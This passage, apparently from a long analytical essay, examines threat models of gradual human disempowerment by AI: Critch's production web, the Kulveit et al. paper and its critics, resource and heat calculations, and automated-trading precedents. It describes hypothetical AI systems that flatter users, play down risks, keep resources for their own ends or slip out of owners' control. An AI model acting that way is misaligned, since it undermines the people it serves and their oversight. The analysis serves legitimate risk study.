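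Another participant thought governments would probably intervene, arguing that the United States and China invade small countries and regulate companies over much less than human extinction, and that aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures would end in extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI system.

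Critch and Christiano both thought that better alignment and cooperation would reduce the danger, and Christiano said they broadly agreed on this. They left open how reliable AI systems would have to be before companies used them. Critch expected companies to accept any system that reliably gave its owner an advantage, even if it was not safe enough for humanity as a whole.

Christiano did not expect markets to prevent the outcome either. He thought many customers would be happy with misaligned systems that kept the board content and passed the best available audits. The two therefore disagreed mainly about what would cause a production web and what researchers should work on, and less about whether one could form.

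Later that year, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how handing over work could become permanent. Once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way to get it done. By then, almost all of those doing anything would be AI systems, and they would not want to reverse the change.

### Owners who accept extinction

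By October 2024, Critch had a different answer to the objection about loyal companies. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) says that some company owners do not mind if humanity dies out. He calls this attitude "successionism" because it accepts machines as humanity's successors. AI systems could obey these owners perfectly and still help build an economy that has no place for people.

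Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate such an economy and to gain power as it grows, until they die too. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. An impression from one person's contacts is weak evidence about developers in general and even weaker evidence about people who own mines and farms.

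His forecast had also become much more pessimistic. He put the chance of human extinction at 35% from an early loss of control over AI, and a further 50% from gradual "industrial dehumanization". In the second case, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050, most likely from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination.

A reader of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* asked why the gradual process would be what causes extinction, since technology powerful enough to drive that process could kill everyone much sooner. Critch agreed that extinction before 2035 was more likely to come from faster causes, and said that his 50% estimate covered only worlds that had avoided them. Another reader pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, so the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction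 was approaching and what to do about it. This is a good objection to the idea that a small minority could win openly, but it is weaker if everyone else relies on that minority's companies.

### What people need and machines do not

None of this explains why the companies would use up farmland or oxygen. Critch and Krueger explain it with an argument from human fragility. People need a much narrower range of conditions than machines do, which is also the starting point of step 7 of the substrate argument. A technology that changes the whole Earth and that nobody can stop might do no serious harm at first. But if the changes keep compounding, many of them will eventually push some condition outside the range people need.

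How likely that is depends partly on what the machines would actually need. The table compares their needs with people's, using typical figures.

| | People | Data centres | Chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Can survive only a few hours at 35 °C and 100% humidity | Usually take in air at 18–27 °C, though the chips run much hotter | Usually kept at 20–22 °C |
| Air | Need oxygen | Need no oxygen | Need almost dust-free air and purified gases |
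| Water | Drink 2–3 litres a day and need far more to grow food | Often use it for cooling, but some designs need very little | Use millions of litres a day in a large plant, purified far beyond drinking standards |
| Energy | About 100 watts each, as food | Electricity | Electricity |

Some machines are more reliable without the air people breathe. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed, nitrogen-filled data centre off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Over two years, its servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, probably in part because oxygen and moisture corrode electronics.

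In other ways, machines need more tightly controlled conditions than people do. A speck of dust too small for anyone to notice can ruin a chip. Chip factories control the air inside the building because cleaning the air of a whole country would be far too expensive. Likewise, a company that wants its servers in nitrogen can fill a container with it and has no need to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Most large changes that suit machines might well kill people, but companies rarely need to make those changes outdoors.

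The danger outdoors comes more from competition for space and from waste. Of the three resources in Critch's story, farmland looks the most vulnerable, since people cannot easily grow food for eight billion in sealed buildings. Fresh water comes next. Chip factories have a reason to keep some of it clean, but no reason to leave any for anyone else. Running out of oxygen is the least convincing threat. The atmosphere loses about 19 of every million oxygen molecules each year, mainly because people burn fuel. At that rate, losing a quarter of its oxygen would take more than 10,000 years.

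### How fast waste heat could become dangerous

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and better engineering cannot prevent this. The rough calculation below, which is not from Critch or his co-authors, estimates how soon this heat alone could change the climate.

World energy use of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has roughly the effect of adding 4 watts per square metre, which is 100 times as much. If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, the number of years it takes to reach that level is

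*n* = ln(100)/ln(1 + *g*).

Four watts of extra heat per square metre would eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C, which would do enormous damage but not make it uninhabitable. If warming rises in proportion to the heat, 16 watts would mean about 12 °C. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that with that much warming, most of the places where people now live would experience heat that the human body cannot survive.

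| Growth in energy use per year | Years to reach 4 W/m² | Years to reach 16 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 233 | 303 |
| 3% | 156 | 203 |
| 10% | 48 | 63 |
| 30% | 18 | 23 |

World energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year since 2000, and at about that rate waste heat is a distant problem. Growth of 30% a year would make it urgent and leave little time to react. Nine years before waste heat reached 4 watts, it would still be only about a tenth of that and hard to detect in the climate. But the growth would be obvious, because energy use would rise almost fourteenfold every decade.

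Several things could stop such growth first. At 30% a year, energy use doubles every 2.6 years, and people often take longer than that to open a mine or build a power line. Self-sufficient machines might build faster, but they would still need metal, sites and somewhere to put their waste. Companies could also produce more with the same energy, or move the most energy-intensive work into space.

Solar power would avoid most of the extra heat, because panels mainly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but it would take up a lot of land. A panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity produces about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. To supply 100 times today's energy use, panels would have to cover about 50 million square kilometres. That is a third of the Earth's land, about as much as all its farmland and pasture, so a machine economy powered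 this way could leave people with nowhere to grow food.

### The investment boom of 2026

The companies now building AI have begun to spend enough to invite comparison with the production web. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

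Data centres still use a small share of the world's energy. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. This is an average of 47 gigawatts, about 0.2% of the 20 terawatts that people use in all forms of energy. The agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a growth rate of about 15% a year. If they somehow kept growing at that rate, they would use as much energy as all of humanity does today after about 43 years.

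The agency also estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. People take about 7,000 times as much from rivers, lakes and wells, mostly for farming. Data centres can still contribute to local shortages, because a single large one in a dry district can compete with a nearby town for water.

The financing has something in common with step 3 of Critch's story, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another. In late November 2026, the Bank of England called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is.

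The companies in Critch's story form a closed loop of production, so they can keep running without selling anything to people. Today's AI companies pay one another in a circle, but they must eventually earn money from customers outside it. The Bank warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. If outside customers do not pay enough, AI companies will order fewer chips and builders will stop work on data centres. That would harm the financial system, but it would show that human buyers still limit what the industry can build.

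Lenders have influence for a similar reason. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and lenders can demand higher interest or refuse to buy them. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing and returns. They also worried that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Elected officials can refuse permits, change electricity prices or limit a site's water use.

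These constraints could disappear at different times. Lenders would lose their influence first if AI companies could pay for construction out of their own profits. Customers would lose theirs if most sales went to other automated companies. Voters could keep theirs longest, because even a fully automated factory needs land and power that a government can withhold. But their influence would last only as long as governments still depend on voters.

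## Gradual disempowerment through the economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud warn that the economy and culture, like governments, could stop depending on people. They presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

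Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions have served people fairly well largely because institutions could not run without people. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need their work, taxes and consent. A king who starves his farmers, for example, soon cannot feed his army. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

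If AI did the work instead, people could still vote and shop, but nobody would need their cooperation. AI might also be more effective than people at following the bad incentives that institutions already have. For example, a lender that profits from confusing its borrowers needs employees to mislead them, and some employees will refuse or do it badly. An AI system could mislead every borrower equally well.

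Kulveit and colleagues do not think institutions inherently serve people's interests. States have seized property and revoked basic rights, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. But even these systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

### The economy

Most adults earn wages and spend them. American households buy about two-thirds of what their country produces, so most companies have to make things people want. Workers can also strike, or leave for a better employer.

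Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other work. If AI did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people would have little other work to move to. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and governments to spend less on training people once they think machines will replace them, which would make people even less able to compete with AI. As wages shrank, companies would sell less to workers and more to one another, as in Critch's production web.

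Human authority could weaken without any change in the law. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical case in which a corporate board overrules its AI and the share price then plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. The directors can still give orders, but they lose money when they do.

Kulveit and colleagues offer little direct evidence for this part of their argument and mainly extrapolate from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". The history of farming gives some reason to doubt their conclusion. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800 and fewer than 2% do now, yet human labour did not become worthless. But farm workers could move into jobs that tractors couldn't do, so this precedent is reassuring only if people can do the new jobs better or more cheaply than AI.

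### Relative and absolute loss

People can lose most of their influence over an economy while getting richer. Suppose AI-run companies start with 1% of all output and grow by 30% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. The AI-run sector is 1/99 the size of the rest at the start, and this ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.02 each year. The two are therefore equal after *n* years, where

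*n* = ln(99)/ln(1.30/1.02) ≈ 19.

| Years from the start | AI-run share of output | Growth in the rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 10 | 10% | 22% |
| 19 | 50% | 46% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% |

If the population stays the same, people who live off the rest of the economy are on average 46% richer after 19 years, but by then they account for only half of output. Many of them might not notice this relative disempowerment.

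They would become poorer in absolute terms only if they lost something they need, such as land, whose supply is fixed. Suppose both sectors spend the same share of their income on renting land. After 19 years, the rest of the economy can afford only half the land, despite its higher income, and after 30 years it can afford 6%. To grow the same amount of food on half the land, farmers would have to raise yields by 3.7% a year, about twice as fast as cereal yields have risen since 1960. The assumption of equal shares is probably too pessimistic, since a data centre needs far less land than a farm for each dollar it earns.

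If most people owned shares in the AI-run sector, its growing profits would make them richer still. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path on which AI takes over people's jobs and they can no longer afford basic necessities. For that to happen, their income from property and the government would also have to stop or fall behind prices, and they would need to have lost the power to change the law.

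### Culture

Culture includes the beliefs, stories and customs that people pass on to one another. It needs living people to carry it on, which limits how much it can harm them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have only a handful. Other customs have survived partly because the people who followed them could feed themselves and raise families.

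AI loosens this limit because it can produce and spread culture without having to live by it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which disputes much of the paper, accepts this point. A group that preached against human survival would normally destroy itself, but if machines did its work, it could remain rich and influential.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will produce more and more of what people watch and read and will exploit their psychological weaknesses. As historical evidence, they cite ideologies that have led people to murder and suicide. These examples show that culture can harm the people who adopt it, but humans created those ideologies, so they are weak evidence of what AI would add.

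Some newer evidence suggests that people become attached to machines quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children lived with robots that could not speak. The children formed strong bonds with the robots within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. The bond itself may be harmless, but companies decide how such robots behave, and a company might prefer that a child want an upgrade.

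*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still decide what to consume, as long as they had most of the money. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who flourished. This process could help protect people from an app that ruins some users' finances, but it would work less well against a slow harm that affects nearly everyone, because few unaffected people would be left to copy.

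### The state, and the example of oil

States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers also need enough consent to avoid strikes and revolts. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. The security forces did not fire on them, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. An automated police force might have fired.

AI could replace people in all of these roles. A government could tax AI companies instead of wages and use machines to fight and keep order. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws are. Officials might come to see human decisions as slow or as a security risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls this view reasonable if the AI is trustworthy and more competent, and compares human rule at that point to letting a ten-year-old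 make big decisions.

The closest real-world comparison in the paper is with rentier states, whose governments rely on income from oil or other natural resources. They need less tax from citizens and so have less reason to bargain with them. A 2001 study by the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

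But oil states vary widely. Norway has saved its oil income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. In Equatorial Guinea, the same president has ruled since 1979, and many people are poor despite the oil. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Many oil states may have been authoritarian before they found oil.

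Norway was already a stable democracy when companies discovered its large oilfields in 1969. This suggests that strong institutions can survive large revenues that require little labour, if the institutions are in place first. However, most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, and even the harshest oil state needs human soldiers. No country has yet had a government that didn't need its people at all, so the oil comparison supports the claim that dependence on citizens matters but cannot show how a state would behave without that dependence.

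### How loss in one area speeds loss in the others

People might try to use their remaining influence in one area to protect themselves in another. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder, because money, laws and public opinion affect one another.

Suppose voters want a law that reserves some jobs for human lorry drivers. The freight companies have grown rich through automation, so they can pay for lobbyists and for advertisements that AI tailors to each voter. Ministers worry that the companies will move abroad and pay their taxes there. Young people see driving as a job for machines and care less about keeping it for humans. The law fails, more drivers lose their jobs, and their union has less money for the next campaign.

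How far this goes depends on how strongly the areas affect one another. As a simple model, suppose that each point of influence people lose in the economy, culture or the state costs them *k* points in each of the other two. Every round of losses is then 2*k* times as large as the one before. When *k* is below 0.5, an initial loss of one point leads to a total loss of

1/(1 − 2*k*).

If *k* is 0.1, the total is 1.25 points, and the damage barely spreads. If *k* is 0.45, the total is ten points. At 0.5 or above, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured *k*, and it could change. It could be negative if people who lost their jobs became more politically active and won back some of what they had lost.

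### Living off property

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could live well on savings, investments and pensions without doing paid work, as many retired people already do. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition from cheap copies would push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left.

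The argument holds only for people who own something. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell expects ownership to become extremely unequal under full automation. For example, ordinary Americans cannot invest in the AI company xAI directly through their retirement accounts, but the sultan of Oman can buy a stake. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Trammell thinks that unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been, essentially only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

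Ownership also depends on who enforces it. Retired people can rely on courts and police that other people run, and they vote in large numbers. But payments can shrink even in a democracy. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor halved it to help balance the budget.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that owning capital would not keep humans in charge by default. A commenter on the post compared humanity to the 18th-century aristocracy, which might have kept its power for a few more decades by holding back the Industrial Revolution. The commenter did not think it should have, and found a peaceful decline of human power much less troubling if AI systems deserve a share of the future, as children do. Many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations after their class lost power, but French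 nobles in the 1790s and Russian nobles after 1917 fared worse because the people who took power no longer recognised their claims.

A reader of the online version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since modern shareholders rarely understand what their companies do yet still receive the profits. One of the paper's authors answered that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the reader's assumptions failing completely, but expected the assumption about AI rights to be the most important and the first to start failing. If AI systems could legally own property, their share of the world's wealth could grow without anyone breaking a law.

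The property objection is therefore a strong argument against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it gives most people little reason for comfort, because they could lose their influence even if a few thousand owners remained rich.

### Warnings from loyal AI

Christiano's objection to the production web, that loyal AI would warn its owners, applies to governments too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries. Once warned, a group this small should be able to reach an agreement, especially since its members would interact repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke it. In the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and then claim the proceeds.

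In the discussion under the paper, another reader doubted that loyal advice would be enough and proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that does what a foolish person wants will not make that person wise. If a chief executive wants to hear that everything is fine, a loyal AI might respect that wish until the company fails. Developers could instead build AI that pushes people towards wiser choices, but then the developers would be deciding what counts as wise. A leader who listened to the AI might also lose the next election, or the company's customers, to someone who promised faster growth.

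Someone else in the discussion thought that ignoring good advice would cause only a limited loss, and quoted an example from Paul Christiano. Suppose AI systems with their own goals control 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on gaining influence over the future. If people spend only a tenth of their 99% on the same thing, the AI systems end up with about 10% of the influence. Their share grows about tenfold, but only once, and people keep the rest. If only 1% of people listened to their advisers, however, humanity might lose far more.

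*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the most convincing case for the paper's conclusion. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Some people still buy truthful AI, but everyone else takes their warnings as an attack and ignores them. People come to believe that it is fine for AI systems to keep some resources for their own purposes, because this justifies what they are already doing.

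This version does not require AI systems to seek power, but it does require them to stay somewhat misaligned for a long time, which may be unstable. Developers would be using millions of very capable AI systems to improve alignment, and those systems would probably either fix the remaining faults or prove dangerous enough to cause a more familiar kind of takeover. The paper's argument is therefore most plausible where AI is good enough for everyone to use and nobody is willing to pay for something better.

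### Whether people would resist

Gradual change gives people time to react. Voters could demand taxes, protected jobs or a slower pace, and they would have more reason to cooperate as things got worse. A reader of the paper asked why politicians would not win elections by pointing out that people were starving while the economy served AI.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, made a broader version of this objection in August 2026. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the social mechanisms by which people respond to new technology, such as protest, organised conflict and differences between political systems. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and portray the public almost as onlookers.

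His examples include the Luddites (English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812) and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. He also doubts that people would lose influence in the same way everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government tightly controls its companies.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a possible point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change society so much that they redirect AI development, perhaps before such AI exists. This resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. With AI, however, the expectation could prevent the outcome, since people who expect to lose control might act in time to keep it.

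Part of this criticism is unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do describe a mechanism, in which competition leads to AI replacing people and institutions then have less reason to serve people. They also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they briefly discuss revolt, which they assume AI-equipped security forces would contain.

But Jedlička is right that they don't seriously try to weigh resistance against the pressures they describe. In the simple model above, he is in effect arguing that *k* is much lower than they assume, or even negative. That undermines any claim that disempowerment is the normal result of continued progress.

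His examples give less reason to think that resistance would succeed. The Luddites failed to stop the spread of power looms, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI, but they did so by striking while the studios still needed writers. Strikes would become less effective as companies needed fewer people, so resistance is most likely to work early, before most people have felt much harm. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it.

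### Stronger claims

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks Kulveit and colleagues are too cautious. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that gradual disempowerment will happen by default even if researchers succeed in aligning AI with its users, and that humans are unlikely to survive it for long. He divides the problem into two phases. People must first align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then stay in control while competing with machines that do everything better.

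Mowshowitz puts less weight than the paper does on the link between taxes and political rights. In 2012, the presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained that 47% of Americans paid no income tax, but those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks it matters more that people can refuse to work or rebel, and expects AI to take away both kinds of leverage.

Mowshowitz's main addition is that many AI systems would stop having owners in any meaningful sense. Owners who insist on approving each decision would fall behind, like the boards in Critch's story. This is a good argument for delegating decisions, but it does not explain why owners would give up the proceeds. As *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes, someone can let an AI invest without supervision and still own what it earns. For Mowshowitz's conclusion to follow, enough people would also have to free their AI systems on purpose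 or be unable to get their money back.

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by the paper. He observed that any individual is already powerless against everyone else combined, yet other people rarely gang up to exploit one person, and he expected rival AI systems to keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replied that the danger does not depend on AI systems working together. People compete fiercely with one another, and that competition does not keep monkeys alive. But people start out owning the companies and writing the laws, which monkeys never did, so the comparison is fair only if people have already lost control of both.

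Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, focuses on governments. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention make it worse. Emergencies then use up the money and experts that governments need for long-term planning, and officials hand more decisions to AI. Eventually, the AI systems keep applying old values after the public's values have changed, and nobody in government knows how to correct the systems.

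In Sahoo's simulation, governments pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for challenging AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. No government of this kind exists to test the model against, so the dates depend on Sahoo's assumptions. The account of how experts get pulled away from prevention is more useful than the dates, since anyone who has worked in an understaffed hospital or ministry could recognise it.

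### From lost influence to existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, but it need not kill everyone. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as such a catastrophe, even if people live comfortably but can never again change the direction of their society. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions of this outcome could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems looking after happy people, so readers who care mainly about welfare may not consider them catastrophic.

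The paper makes its claims with different degrees of confidence. It says that if the economy, culture and the state all drifted away from human interests together, people would "likely" be unable to command resources or influence events. With enough disempowerment, they "may" be unable to keep themselves alive. It also says that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", though the abstract of the ICML version does not mention extinction.

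Others have made rough guesses. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that if researchers solve technical alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. One reader of the paper put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, including extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, at around 40%. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain.

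People could lose the ability to change course long before anyone died. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), who thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away. Dalrymple thought extinction might be 10 to 20 years away, because robots would take longer to replace physical work.

The step from powerlessness to extinction is the least developed part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues support it by noting that human flourishing takes a lot of resources, but survival takes far fewer. Giving eight billion people $3 a day each, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would cost about $9 trillion a year, or roughly 5% of world output after adjusting for prices. In the growth example, total output rises 28-fold in 30 years, so the same payments would cost about 0.2% of it. If food and land became 100 times as expensive,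 however, the payments would no longer keep anyone alive. Extinction would therefore require necessities to become enormously more expensive, or whoever controlled the economy to refuse people even a tiny share of it.

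## Automated competition in stock markets and computer security

In stock trading and computer security, automated systems already compete faster than people can follow, and people keep adding controls to both fields. Although neither field has anything close to self-sufficient machines, both have a record of whether the added controls made competition safer or more dangerous.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

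On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes. It partly recovered and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together, and their staff released the main findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

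The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. A fund manager wanted to protect its shares against a fall by selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth more than $4 billion. An earlier sale of that size had taken the manager over five hours, using staff and several programs. This time it used a single program, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes.

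| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, and the price falls by a further 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |

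High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They seldom hold anything for long, so they began selling to one another. In the 14 seconds before the halt, they traded 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200. Because the fund manager's program sold at a rate based on trading volume, this trading made it sell faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

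A simple model shows how such a rule can run away. Suppose that other business comes to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute. The program then settles at a selling rate of

0.09*B*/(1 − 0.09*m*).

If *B* is 10,000 and *m* is 1, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. It sells about 1,640 if *m* is 5, and 9,000 if *m* is 10. If *m* is more than about 11, it sells faster every minute until it has nothing left. The blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' warning that a large automated sale can cause extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices. The regulators added that heavy trading is not necessarily a reliable sign that a market has enough buyers.

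The disruption then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check for errors. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders, priced at one cent or $100,000, that nobody had meant to trade on, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

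The firms' pauses and the exchange's halt were nearly the same control, but they had opposite effects. The exchange stopped everyone at once, so no seller could get ahead of the others and buyers had a moment to return. A firm that stopped alone left the market with one fewer buyer. The exchange's halt lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to judge what a market is worth, so machines probably did much of the early buying afterward.

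It is still unclear how much blame the fund manager deserves. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) found no single culprit and pointed out that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. The program's sales support him, because the harm they did depended on the state of the market. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the halt, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so afterwards, while prices were rising.

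The regulators' findings did not mention Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London. In 2015, American prosecutors charged him with trying to push prices down by placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists disagree about how much his orders mattered. But his part took five years to become public, even though the crash had been studied closely, which gives some support to the worry that people cannot follow such markets even in hindsight.

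### How the later circuit breakers performed

In 2010 the United States already had a circuit breaker that would halt the whole market after a large fall. But from 2:30 pm only a 20% fall in the Dow could trigger it, and the Dow fell about 9%. Regulators began adding breakers for individual shares that June, and replaced them in 2013 with price bands. For most of the day, nobody can trade a large company's shares more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that company stops for five minutes. The whole market now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

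| Date | Halts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2015 | 1,278 five-minute halts in US shares and funds | Some funds traded far below the value of what they held. |
| 4 and 7 January 2016 | China's whole market, at falls of 5% and 7% | Selling sped up, and regulators dropped the rule after four trading days. |
| 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | The whole US market, at a fall of 7% | Trading resumed in an orderly way, and no day's fall reached 13%. |

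In the 2015 case, a control caused a new problem. Exchange-traded funds hold a basket of shares, and traders keep a fund's price in line by comparing it with the prices of those shares. When the exchanges halted trading in some of the shares, traders could no longer make the comparison, and many stopped buying the funds. Several funds that held shares of ordinary large companies traded more than a third lower for a few minutes, though the shares had fallen far less. The exchanges then changed how trading restarts after a halt.

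China's breaker did worse because its two thresholds were so close together. Once trading had paused after a 5% fall, investors hurried to sell before the market closed for the day at 7%. On 7 January trading lasted only about a quarter of an hour in total. Hui Chen and colleagues later showed in a theoretical paper, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, that a breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold, and so make a halt more likely.

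By contrast, the March 2020 halts seem to have worked as their designers intended. A review by the exchanges reached the same conclusion, though the exchanges were judging their own system. The market still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, but the pandemic was a good reason for shares to be worth less. A pause can help when trading itself has pushed prices away from what people think shares are worth, but it can't do much when prices fall because of bad news.

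Overall, the evidence supports the controls. American markets have had wild days since 2010, but they have not had another crash in which shares in large companies sold for a cent. The evidence only partly supports the worry that controls will need further controls. The price bands introduced in 2013 did require new rules after 2015, but those rules only adjusted the bands, and people could still understand and change them. China switched off its circuit breaker instead of adding rules to it.

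### Price swings too fast for people

Most automated price swings are far smaller and shorter than the flash crash. In a 2013 paper, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for them in American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a swing if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

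Johnson and colleagues noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to see that a king is in danger. Price swings were much more common below roughly that duration, which the researchers took as the point where people stop taking part and only machines are trading.

In 2012, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon studied similar events and attributed most of them to a type of order, allowed under American rules, that lets a trader take the available offers on several exchanges at once. If they are right, many of these swings each came from one impatient trader and a badly designed rule, and few came from machines competing with each other.

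Almost all of these price swings ended before anyone noticed, and prices returned to their earlier levels. Traders whose orders went through at the wrong moment lost money. But 18,520 small swings led to only one flash crash in five years, so they do not usually build on one another.

### Pricing software that stops competing

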